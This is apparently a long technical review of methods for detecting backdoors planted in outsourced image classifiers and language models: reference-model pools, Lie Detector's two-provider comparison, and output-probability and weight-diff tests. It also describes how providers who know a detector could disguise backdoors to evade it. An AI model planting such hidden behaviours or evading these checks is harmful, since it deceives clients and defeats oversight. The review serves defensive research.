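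To make each backdoored model, the researchers picked one class at random and added a whole category of foreign images to it, such as the fruit and vegetables they put into "horse". They avoided the category that a clean model already assigned to that class most often, because an attacker would gain least from it. In the experiments, the authority did not know which category the provider had used.

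### The score and the threshold

A model's score is the median of its distances to the clean models in the pool, excluding itself if it is one of them. Suppose an authority has only five clean models, and the returned model is 0.031, 0.034, 0.036, 0.040 and 0.090 away from them. Its score is 0.036, and using the median keeps the one odd clean model, at 0.090, from distorting the result.

The authority then has to decide whether 0.036 is too high, and this is what the backdoored models in the pool are for. It scores every model in the pool and looks for the threshold that best separates the two kinds, using Youden's J:

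J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the test flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean models that it passes. A perfect test has a J of 1. A test that labels every model clean has a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 1, so its J is 0, the same as for random guessing. If half the models are backdoored, the share of correct verdicts is (J + 1)/2.

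Suppose the five clean models score 0.020, 0.022, 0.023, 0.025 and 0.034, and five backdoored ones score 0.030, 0.041, 0.045, 0.052 and 0.060.

| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0275 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.0320 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.0375 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.8 |

The lowest and highest thresholds have the same J. Berta and colleagues choose the higher threshold in such ties, so the returned model, at 0.036, passes. It would have failed at the lower threshold. J gives equal weight to missing a backdoor and accusing an honest provider, so an authority that considers one error worse can choose its threshold by another measure.

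To estimate how well the test works, the researchers treated each of the 28 models in turn as the suspect and set the threshold with the other 27. They tried every combination of five kinds of reference input, five distances and four ways of combining the distances across inputs. The cosine distance between logits, combined by taking its standard deviation across inputs, was the most reliable, and the results below use it.

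### Triggers that are natural objects

Most backdoor detectors look for something an attacker could add to a picture. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest alteration that pushes every image into one class. Both it and K-Arm, a later and generally stronger detector, flag a model if they find an unusually small alteration. If an attacker has trained the network to classify green cars as frogs, these detectors have no small alteration to find, because no small patch turns a photograph of a dog into a green car.

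Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* that an attacker can plant such a backdoor by changing only the labels of a few existing photographs, so filters that look for signs of editing also fail.

In Berta and colleagues' tests on normally trained CIFAR-10 models, K-Arm had a J of 0.36, or 19 correct verdicts out of 28. Random guessing would do at least as well about 4% of the time. DFTND, which looks for a single alteration that works as well on many images as one made for each image, scored 0 because it called every model clean. Its highest suspicion score was 14.22, against a threshold of 100. The reference pool reached 0.86, or 26 correct verdicts, with ordinary test photographs as reference inputs.

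The comparison is somewhat uneven, because K-Arm and DFTND don't get 27 reference models trained on the same job. The researchers also tried ModelDiff as an alternative distance with the same pool of reference models, and it scored 0.79, so the pool seems to account for much of the advantage.

Sun and colleagues had already built SODA, a detector for natural triggers. It raises the activation of each neuron in a late layer and records how much the score of every class changes. If the pattern of changes for one class is very different from the rest, SODA treats that class as the likely target. In one network, the attacker had relabelled pictures of the digit 8 on a blue background as 3. The pattern for class 3 correlated at 0.45 with the average of the other classes, while the remaining nine classes had correlations between 0.60 and 0.74.

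SODA correctly classified all 21 networks in its original tests, 14 of them backdoored, in less than three minutes each. It also identified the target class and the class the attacker had taken the pictures from, which the mystery-shopping test doesn't do. But on Berta and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 models, its J was only 0.07, even with the best of its recommended settings.

The gap may exist because the two groups used different kinds of backdoor. The green cars and blue-background digits were already in the training data under another label, whereas CIFAR-10 contains no fruit. SODA also works only if the target class stands out from the others. When Berta and colleagues put a backdoor into all ten classes, SODA scored 0.14, but the reference pool scored 1.00 with test photographs because so many backdoors changed the model more. SODA's perfect results on its developers' own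 networks were a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. The same could be true of the reference pool, since Berta and colleagues also built every model they tested it on.

### Asking for adversarial training

The authority chooses the job, so it can choose one that makes backdoors easier to detect. Berta and colleagues recommend asking for adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. At each training step, the server searches for the change to each image that raises the network's error the most, without changing any pixel by more than a limit ε. It then trains on the changed images. In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise

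sum over images of [maximum over changes no larger than ε of the loss]

The researchers used limits of 4 and 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. With ordinary test photographs, J on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.86 to 1.00 at both limits. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, J rose from 0.86 to 1.00 at the lower limit but stayed at 0.86 at the higher one. K-Arm didn't benefit, and scored about 0 on all the adversarially trained models.

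An increase from 0.86 to 1.00 is a difference of two models out of 28, which could be luck in any single comparison. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models were also trained with a million extra computer-generated images and for 400 epochs instead of at most 100, and either change may have made honest models more alike. The Imagenette recipe changed much less, so its improvement at the lower limit is better evidence that adversarial training itself helps.

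Berta and colleagues don't explain why adversarial training should help. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) reported that networks of different designs become more similar as they become more resistant to adversarial changes to their inputs. This may be the reason, since a backdoored model would be easier to pick out if clean models were more alike.

However, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) found that adversarially trained networks agreed on the top class less often than normally trained ones on ordinary photographs. They agreed more often only on "inverted" images, which are pictures altered until one of the networks represents them like a different picture. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) connected the early layers of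 one network to the later layers of another. It likewise found that adversarially trained pairs were the most compatible when the connection was fitted on synthetic images of this kind.

These findings suggest that adversarial training should help most with artificial inputs. On CIFAR-10, however, it helped with ordinary photographs, while J for the inputs generated from the suspect model stayed at 0.86. The studies don't contradict each other, because they used different distances and different artificial images. Still, the case for requiring adversarial training rests on a few experimental results that don't yet have a good explanation.

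### Harder datasets

The test also worked with other network designs. On normally trained CIFAR-10 models, test photographs gave a J of 1.00 for two of these designs, including a vision transformer, and 0.86 for a third. The dataset mattered more. The table gives J for normally trained models on four datasets. Imagewoof contains photographs of dog breeds, and the VGGFace2 task was to recognise 100 people by their faces.

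| Reference inputs | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | Imagewoof | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test photographs | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Test photographs altered to raise the model's error | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Training photographs | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Inputs generated from the suspect model | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

Berta and colleagues conclude that the method works on different datasets, since each column contains at least one good result and the authority can choose its inputs. But the best inputs for Imagewoof were among the worst for VGGFace2, so an authority would have to experiment on its own pool to find the right inputs for its task. Picking the best of several results from 28 models also makes the test look better than it is.

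The backdoor in the face recogniser was created by adding photographs of one more person to somebody else's class. A stranger's face is much closer to the ordinary data than fruit is to horses, which may be why the backdoor was harder to find. The researchers suggest that the lack of adversarial training could be the reason, but they did not test this. In either case, the authority can avoid the problem by ordering an easier job, though a good result would then be weaker evidence of how the provider treats a customer with photographs of faces.

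### Generating inputs from the suspect model

A test photograph contains no trigger, so it can only reveal a backdoor's side effects. If the authority could guess what the trigger looks like, it could test for the backdoor directly. Berta and colleagues try to derive this guess from the suspect model by looking for images that the model confidently assigns to a class they look nothing like.

First, they take a training photograph of a horse and record h, the list of activations it produces in the last layer before the logits. They then search for another list, g, that minimises

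0.1 × cosine similarity of h and g − probability of "horse" given g

The search therefore favours activations that point in a different direction from the real horse's but still make the model answer "horse".

Suppose the layer has two activations, one for horse-like shapes and one for fruit-like textures, and the photograph gives h = (4, 0). In a backdoored model, the logit for "horse" is the sum of the two activations, and the only other class has a logit of 0. The list g = (0, 4), which contains only fruit texture, has a cosine similarity of 0 with h and a "horse" probability of 98%, so the formula gives −0.98. The horse's own activations give 0.1 − 0.98 = −0.88, which is worse. In a clean model, the fruit activation adds nothing to the "horse" logit, so the same g has a "horse" probability of only 50% and the formula gives −0.50. The search therefore has to keep some of the horse's shape.

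The second step turns the activations into a picture. The researchers train a small image-generating network until its picture produces activations close to g in the suspect model and the model still classifies the picture as "horse". They keep the picture if the model gives the intended class a probability of at least 50%, and otherwise start again from another photograph. They make ten pictures per class.

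For the model with fruit hidden in its "horse" class, the pictures generated for "horse" looked like fruit. A clean model shouldn't classify them as horses, so the distance between the two models on these inputs is large. Like Neural Cleanse, the search requires the suspect model's weights, but it doesn't assume that the trigger is small or can be added to an existing photograph.

### Providers who know the test

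With unsuspecting providers, generated inputs did better than test photographs only on Imagewoof, and they were nearly useless on VGGFace2. They were more clearly useful against a provider that knows how the authority measures distance. To simulate such a provider, Berta and colleagues trained backdoored models to also answer ordinary images much as a clean model would. This disguise weakens any comparison based on ordinary photographs, but generated inputs are designed to find the trigger itself.

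The backdoor tended to work less often in the most heavily disguised models. The researchers excluded models whose attack success rate was below 25%, since an attacker would have had little use for them.

In the most realistic experiment, the suspects were 25 clean and 25 backdoored Imagenette models, all adversarially trained. Fifteen of the backdoored ones were disguised. The authority's pool of 28 was a random sample from a larger collection that also included disguised models, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 such samples. J was 0.68 with generated inputs and 0.39 with test photographs, while K-Arm scored 0.

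Using all 180 models in the collection as the pool raised the two figures only to 0.72 and 0.48. In a separate experiment without disguised models, enlarging the pool beyond a very small size made little difference. The test's remaining errors therefore seem to come mostly from the overlap between clean and backdoored models, which an authority can't remove by training more models.

The authority may not need to predict the disguise. When the researchers set the threshold using only undisguised backdoors, tests with generated inputs still detected most kinds of disguised model well. But the researchers designed the disguise themselves and acknowledge that someone may find a better one.

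### How far to trust a verdict

With a J of 0.68, about 84% of verdicts are correct when half the models are backdoored. Probably far fewer than half of providers are dishonest. Suppose that one provider in 20 plants backdoors, and the test misses 16% of backdoored models and flags 16% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 providers, it would flag 42 of the 50 dishonest ones and 152 of the 950 honest ones. Nearly four in five flagged providers would be honest, so a flag would justify a closer investigation but not a penalty.

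The perfect scores also leave room for error. Berta and colleagues calculate that, at 95% confidence, the true J could be as low as 0.80 when a test scores 1.00 on 28 models, and as low as 0.58 when it scores 0.86. The false-alarm rate is based on only the 14 clean models. By the same kind of calculation, a test that flags none of them could still flag up to 19% of clean models in the long run. Even these limits assume that the verdicts are independent, but all 28 relied on nearly the same pool.

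Honest but careless work can also look like a backdoor. A provider might train for fewer epochs than agreed to save money, or overlook an instruction, and its model would differ more from the clean ones. The researchers reply that customers would want to know about these lapses too. That is fair, but an authority still has to tell sabotage from poor service before accusing a provider.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe false alarms as a major issue throughout the US government's TrojAI programme, often because detectors mistook ordinary classification errors for backdoors. The programme responded by setting minimum accuracy standards for its test models, but an authority can't control how well a provider trains its models. It could instead deliberately train a few clean models badly and see how many its test flags as backdoored.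 Berta and colleagues did not include such models in their pools.

With three search steps per image, the lower of the two strengths they used, each step of adversarial training takes roughly four times as much computation as a normal one, so training 28 models takes about as much computation as 112 normal runs. With ten search steps, it takes about as much as 308. Either amount is far too much for the carmaker with a few thousand photographs, but an authority could use the same pool to test many providers. By comparison, Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI trained 19,264 models for its tests. A pool of 28 can be enough for mystery shopping because it covers only one job, and a different dataset or architecture would need a new pool.

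The authority also has to be able to repeat the provider's training. If the provider trains on private data, as the makers of large commercial models do, nobody outside can train clean models for comparison.

Even a reliable verdict applies only to the model that the authority ordered. A provider that plants backdoors in one in ten jobs, chosen at random, has a 90% chance of passing a test of a single order. The authority would need 22 orders to have a 90% chance of receiving at least one backdoored model. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, an honest provider would have a 68% chance of failing at least one of the 22 tests.

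A real attacker would probably choose its victims more carefully, and a provider that suspects a test can train that model honestly. Berta and colleagues say the authority can reuse its pool only as long as the job remains secret. Their best results came from adversarial training on well-known research datasets. Paying customers rarely order this, so the jobs on which the test works best may also be the easiest for a provider to recognise.

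## Can two models from two providers expose a backdoor?

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for a client who has neither the honest servers that RTTD needs nor the pool of models that mystery shopping needs. The client orders the same job from two independent providers and compares the finished models, without knowing whether either is clean.

Comparing two models on ordinary inputs exposes a backdoor only if the backdoor changes the answers to those inputs. Lie Detector instead searches for inputs on which the two models disagree. In the earlier example of the bomb sticker, the two models' scores differ by exactly x3, the measurement that detects the sticker. This difference is zero for every ordinary sign, but a search that can change the input would raise x3 and find the sticker.

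The client can therefore detect a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary answers, but it must find the trigger, or something that works like it. It needs both models' weights to do that.

### Searching for disagreement

The client takes about 1,000 clean examples and looks for one alteration that it can apply to all of them. As in Neural Cleanse, the alteration consists of a mask m and a pattern Δ. For a classifier, the search minimises

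b × target loss + a × CKA + λ × (|m| + |Δ|)

The target loss is low when the suspect model gives the altered images the suspected target class. CKA measures how similar the two models' activations are on the altered images, so this term favours alterations that the models process differently. The last term keeps the alteration small. The client sets a, b and λ to balance the three. (The preprint prints the first two terms with the opposite signs, which would steer the search away from the target and towards agreement. The formula above follows the paper's explanation.)

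Suppose the first provider has planted a yellow-square backdoor, the second provider is honest, and a = b = 1 and λ = 0.01. The search might consider these three alterations to photographs of stop signs, with invented numbers:

| Alteration | Target loss | CKA | Size × λ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Small picture of a real speed-limit sign | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
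| Faint speckle | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

Without the CKA term, the yellow square and the pasted speed-limit sign would both score 0.25. The pasted sign fools both models in the same way, which shows that it is not a backdoor.

The client doesn't know which model is the suspect or which class is the target, but it can try each model and each class in turn. It can't try every possible output of a model that writes text, because there are too many. The formula for such models uses the attacker's chosen text, which a real client wouldn't know. If the experiments supplied that text to the search, their results for these models are better than a client could expect.

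Wang and colleagues present the method as free of assumptions about the attack. That seems too strong, because the mask, the single pattern and the size penalty are all suited to a particular kind of trigger. A green car is not that kind of trigger, and none of the attacks they list for image classifiers uses a natural object.

### Fine-tuning the suspects

The speckle in the table is an adversarial pattern, an alteration that fools a network although nobody planted it. Clean models have such patterns too, and one that fools the first model may not fool the second. A search for disagreement may even favour these patterns. If neither model had a backdoor, the search in the example would return the speckle.

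The second stage is meant to separate planted triggers from accidental ones. The client fine-tunes each model on 10% of the clean data and measures how often the recovered trigger works before and after. It flags the model if

attack success rate before − attack success rate after > 0.2

The client would flag the model if fine-tuning cut the yellow square's success rate from 95% to 40%, but would pass it if the speckle's fell only from 80% to 72%. The reasoning is that clean training makes a network forget a backdoor but has less effect on an accidental weakness, which the network didn't learn separately.

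For CIFAR-10, 10% of the training data is 5,000 images, or about 40 steps with batches of 128. The patch backdoor of Seddik and colleagues faded in fewer steps, so a single pass might be enough to expose it. But a server can train a backdoor into a model throughout training, and the one that Souly and colleagues put into a language model faded only slowly. The rule classifies a recovered trigger as accidental if it still works after fine-tuning, so it would misclassify a durable backdoor, which is the kind a client should worry about most.

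The rule also can't flag a model whose recovered trigger works less than 20% of the time to begin with, although on CIFAR-10 such a trigger can still work more often than chance.

### Results

For each attack on image classifiers, Wang and colleagues tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet-18 models. The triggers were a patch, a blended pattern and ISSBA, a faint alteration that differs from image to image. They also tested CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures in words. For these they used ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack. The preprint gives these results:

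| Model | Dataset | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 97.5–100% | 0–5% |
| CLIP | Caltech101 | 95–100% | 0–5% |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 90–95% | 0–5% |
| LLaVA | COCO | 92.5–95% | 0–5% |
| LLaVA | Flickr-30K | 90% | 5–10% |

Few models were tested. Even if the test catches all 20 backdoored models, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and if it flags none of ten clean models, its true false positive rate could be as high as 26%. The percentages can't be simple counts of models, since 97.5% of 20 is 19.5. They presumably average several tests of the same models, which adds less information than testing new ones.

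The result for ISSBA is somewhat surprising, because the search looks for one fixed pattern and ISSBA doesn't use one. The search may have found a different alteration that triggers the same behaviour.

The published version reports average gains over earlier detectors of 4.4% for ordinary classifiers, 1.7% for models such as CLIP and 10.6% for models that generate text. (The preprint reported 5.4%, 1.6% and 11.9%.) Wang and colleagues describe Lie Detector as the first effective method for language models that also take images. The comparison favors Lie Detector, since the earlier detectors examine a single model. On LLaVA, the earlier detector TED caught 10% of the backdoored models and flagged at least 50% of the clean ones, which is worse than random guessing. TED was not designed for such models, so beating it there means little. SEER is a fairer comparison because it was built for models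 that combine images and text. It caught 80–85% of the backdoored models and flagged 5–15% of the clean ones, and Lie Detector still did better overall.

A separate experiment tested what the second stage adds. The trigger search alone caught 90–100% of backdoored models but flagged 10–30% of clean ones, depending on the network. Adding the fine-tuning test eliminated these false alarms without missing any more backdoors. So every backdoor that the search had caught lost more than 20 points, and none of the clean models' accidental triggers did. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning test works against ordinary attacks. The CIFAR-10 triggers in this experiment were four by four pixels, or 1.6% of the picture, which suits a search for small alterations.

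Lie Detector requires the client to commission a second full training run, and to run the search and fine-tune both models itself. This is manageable for ResNet-18, but the preprint lists about 100 times as much computation for LLaVA. A client who outsourced training for lack of hardware may also lack the hardware for these steps.

### Which inputs produced the CKA gap?

Wang and colleagues also report CKA at four depths in the network, with the fourth layer the deepest:

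| Layer | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

These figures were probably measured on images that carry the trigger, in which case they don't show that a backdoor changes how a network handles everyday inputs. The table doesn't name the inputs, but the method computes CKA on triggered images, and the researchers attribute the drop to triggers distorting the features in deeper layers.

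The gap should be large on triggered images. The backdoored network has to put a stickered stop sign and a stickered warning sign in the same class, so its deeper layers probably represent them more similarly, while the clean network still distinguishes them. The figures support using the fourth layer for the search, but they don't measure how far apart the two models would be on a client's own photographs.

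### The theorem about similarity

Wang and colleagues justify using CKA with what they call the Task-Driven Representational Similarity Theorem, which states that two models' consistency on a task is proportional to the CKA between their activations. Taken literally, the theorem means that halving CKA halves the consistency.

CKA can change without behavior changing, and vice versa. In a layer of 100 equally active, uncorrelated neurons, multiplying one neuron's activations by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves every answer the same, but the CKA between the old and new layers is about 0.10. Conversely, swapping the output weights for "stop" and "speed limit" leaves the CKA of the earlier layers at 1, but makes the network confuse the two signs every time.

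Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that this freedom is very general in two-layer linear networks, which compute W2·W1·x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with Q·W1 and W2 with W2·Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output. In one network that solved its task perfectly, they arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They found the same separation of activations from behaviour in simulations of nonlinear networks.

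Activations may track behaviour more closely in trained networks than in these constructions. Braun and colleagues also found that if a network must keep working when its weights change slightly at random, it has much less freedom in its activations, which then have to reflect the task. But even among ordinary trained models, the link varies by dataset. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, pairs with higher CKA tended to have more similar accuracy. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and in many pairs with low CKA both models were accurate.

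*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that, under its definitions, similar representations guarantee similar function on every task derived from the inputs. The converse doesn't hold, because models with similar function may discard different irrelevant details and so can have different representations. This result doesn't support the theorem, which claims a proportionality and uses CKA. Athanasiadis and colleagues also point out that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so there is no natural threshold below which a value becomes suspicious.

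Lie Detector can work without the theorem, but it needs a clean and a backdoored model to process triggered inputs differently, and it needs the search to find such inputs. The experiments support both conditions for the attacks tested. Wang and colleagues also report that CKA worked better in their detector than three other similarity measures, which is a practical reason to use it.

### Two providers, one backdoor

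Lie Detector can in principle still detect backdoors when both providers are malicious, provided they use different triggers. Each trigger works on only one model, so the models disagree on inputs containing either trigger. Comparison fails if both models have the same backdoor, much as RTTD can fail when servers collude.

Suppose both traffic-sign models respond to the yellow square and process it similarly, so that CKA on the stickered images is 0.90 instead of 0.40. The square's total rises from 0.65 to 1.15, which is higher than the speckle's 0.97, so the search picks the speckle. The speckle still works after fine-tuning, so both models pass. With a smaller weight on CKA, the search could still find the square, and the fine-tuning test would then flag both models. But the search would be relying on the target loss and the size penalty, as Neural Cleanse does, and the second model would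 contribute nothing.

Wang and colleagues list two backdoored models as a possible outcome, but the preprint's tables don't report such pairs separately. Even two honest providers could return models with the same backdoor if someone had poisoned the client's data before the client sent it out.

### Attackers who know the test

The threat model excludes adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the test, by assuming that a malicious provider doesn't know how the client will test the model. Wang and colleagues write that this assumption keeps the framework robust against such attacks, but it doesn't show whether the framework would withstand them. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, tried to defeat their own method with informed attackers.

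A provider that knows how the detector works could try to evade it in several ways. It has the client's clean data, so it can run the fine-tuning test itself and keep training until the trigger loses less than 20 points. It can spread the trigger over the whole picture, so that the size penalty hinders the search. It can also train unusually heavily or lightly on poisoned examples. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that this weakens detectors that reconstruct the trigger, as Lie Detector does. Wang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data unless they stated otherwise.

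## Does behavioural comparison work for language models?

Comparing how models behave can expose a backdoor in a text generator, but researchers have tested this on only a few small models, mostly against attackers who were not trying to evade detection. Nearly all the models in the earlier schemes were classifiers, including the BERT news classifier used to test RTTD. Jia and colleagues left text generators to later work because they knew of no suitable distance measure for comparing them.

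### What changes when a model writes text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, turns the logits into probabilities with softmax, and usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities. The same model therefore often gives different answers to the same prompt, so a difference between two answers doesn't show that they came from different models.

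A language model also has no short list of output classes. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10^255 different 50-token answers, and the attacker could have chosen any of them. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, but *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that it can also be the topic of the prompt or a mention of recent events.

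### Comparing next-token probabilities

The client can avoid the randomness of sampling by not letting the models write at all.

1. Choose some texts, such as typical prompts followed by good answers.
2. Feed each text to both models. At every position, record the probability that each model gives to every possible next token.
3. Compare the two lists of probabilities at each position.
4. Combine the results over all positions.

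Behavioural comparison treats a language model as a classifier with one class per token, so measures such as KL divergence work at each position. Both models have to use the same vocabulary.

Suppose the carmaker has paid a provider to fine-tune a model that answers drivers' questions. One test text begins "If the brake warning light comes on,", and for simplicity, only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Honestly trained copy | Returned model | Ratio |
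|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.9000 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| slow | 0.0998 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ignore | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 100 |

The KL divergence is only 0.019. If the models agreed at the other 999 positions in the test, the average would be about 0.00002, which the client could easily mistake for noise. But a client who looked at individual tokens would notice that "ignore" has become 100 times as likely. Sampling would be less informative. If the client drew ten continuations from the returned model, there would be an 82% chance that none began with "ignore".

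Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such tokens automatically. For each token at each position they calculate

Δ = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the original model

Kocher and colleagues list the tokens with the largest Δ at every position, then count how often each token appears in these lists. The texts can be ordinary web pages, since a model fine-tuned on documents about cakes may favour "cake" even in passages unrelated to baking. On models with deliberately implanted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The method is designed to reveal what a model learned from fine-tuning, and can't be used to determine whether what it learned is harmful.

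### Comparing sampled answers

Some services return only text. For these, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. They count two answers to the same prompt as similar if they have the same tokens in the same positions. The distance between the models, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

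average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose one model answers "stop now" and "stop soon", and the other answers "drive on" and "drive home". The two answers from each model match in one position, and answers from different models match in none, so the distance is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the client shuffles the four answers into new pairs and recalculates. Both other pairings give −1. But with only three possible pairings, the p-value can't go below 1/3, so a real test needs many more answers.

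With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each model, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real difference about three quarters of the time. The differences came from compressing the model's weights or watermarking its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights.

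A distance for text generators existed before Jia and colleagues published RTTD, but its developers had tested it on substituted and altered models, not on backdoors. This earlier distance also compares answers one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. If one model says "turn left" or "keep right" with equal probability, and another says "turn right" or "keep left" with equal probability, the distance between them is zero.

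A client with a trusted copy of the model can combine sampling with probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that draws one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy. The test then ranks the service's answer using the copy's probabilities. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

### Tests that detect almost any change

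A client may also worry that a provider will alter a model after delivery. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitor services by sending the single letter "x" over and over and recording the logarithms of the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These values fluctuate even if the model stays the same, because the service processes requests in changing batches and on different machines. The researchers therefore average each token's value over several requests, and calculate

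S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

They shuffle the requests to see how large S would be by chance.

In trials on five open models, the test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Its overall AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers also monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but no provider confirmed what had happened.

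Chauvin and colleagues mention backdoors as a reason for monitoring, but didn't test any. Their test was much less sensitive to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, than to ordinary fine-tuning. After 256 training steps, LoRA moved the weights of one model only about 1/250 as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. A backdoor added with LoRA might be hard to detect with a one-letter prompt.

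*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a model's text output. This is useful because only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned log probabilities. The method looks for prompts on which the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. When sampling is set to be as predictable as possible, a service normally returns the same token every time, but on these prompts it returns sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The researchers tried the method on 131 services, and it costs about one thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests. It detects changes of any kind and was not designed specifically for backdoors.

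Such sensitivity is useful only if the model isn't supposed to change. A client who has paid for fine-tuning already knows the model has changed. Berta and colleagues rejected near-tied inputs to image classifiers for a similar reason.

### Telling a backdoor from the training the client ordered

Legitimate fine-tuning also changes how a model behaves on text unrelated to its training data. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test could detect the change after only 42 training steps from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. A difference from the original model is therefore not evidence of a backdoor by itself. The client needs to know how much, and in what ways, legitimate fine-tuning would have changed the same model.

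*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested a comparison with such a baseline. The models were fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, and wrote code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a secret phrase in the prompt made the model's code contact a different web address.

The comparison gives the original and fine-tuned models six example tasks with their correct answers. It lists the tokens that fine-tuning made at least twice as likely at the same kind of position in three or more tasks, and shows how many of 31 honestly fine-tuned models have the same change. A large language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads this list and a short brief stating what the client ordered, then judges whether the fine-tuned model does anything else that affects security. Bulut also tried a simple script that flags a model if the top entry on the list scores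 above a threshold.

| Models tested | Flagged by GPT-6 Astra | Flagged by the script |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers trained | 46 of 47 | 39 of 47 |
| Clean, trained on separate data | 1 of 160 | 10 of 320 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 41 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 1 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

None of the six tasks contained the secret phrase. Bulut included a backdoored model only if it followed the hidden rule in at most 2% of its answers to prompts without the phrase, so a client reading ordinary answers would have seen almost nothing wrong. But the wrong address had become more likely where the right one belonged. The two-task argument predicts this kind of side effect, which was visible in the probabilities even though it rarely changed the answers.

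The test favoured the client in one respect, because all six example answers contained a web address, which is what the backdoor changed. The list would probably have been less useful if the backdoor had affected something missing from the examples. Bulut used one small model for this comparison and did not test an attacker who knew the method.

The brief helps distinguish a change the client ordered from a secret one, which a distance can't do. For example, a client might want its code moved to a new web address, and a model that does this as ordered could be as far from the original as one that does it secretly. Bulut tested the effect of the brief using a summary of the weight changes instead of the probabilities. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models when the brief ruled out any change of address. It flagged only one when the brief allowed the exact change the model made,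 and 42 when the brief allowed a change to a different address.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model about 15 times the size of Bulut's. The hidden behaviours included a fixed reply, a favourite topic and a negative view of one person. They measured how high a word related to the backdoor ranked among the changes each method found. This measure is useful for comparing methods but can't serve as a detector, because a real client wouldn't know which word to look for. On the unmodified backdoors, comparing output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method.

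Each backdoor had a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls. In one, refusal words ranked high in a model with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, but they also ranked high in its harmless control, so fine-tuning had caused the change rather than the backdoor. An original model alone is therefore not a sufficient baseline.

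Comparing outputs also failed when the researchers suppressed a backdoor's effects on ordinary text. Comparing weights still detected the backdoor in most of these cases, but other modifications hid it from weight comparison. No single method worked against both kinds of evasion.

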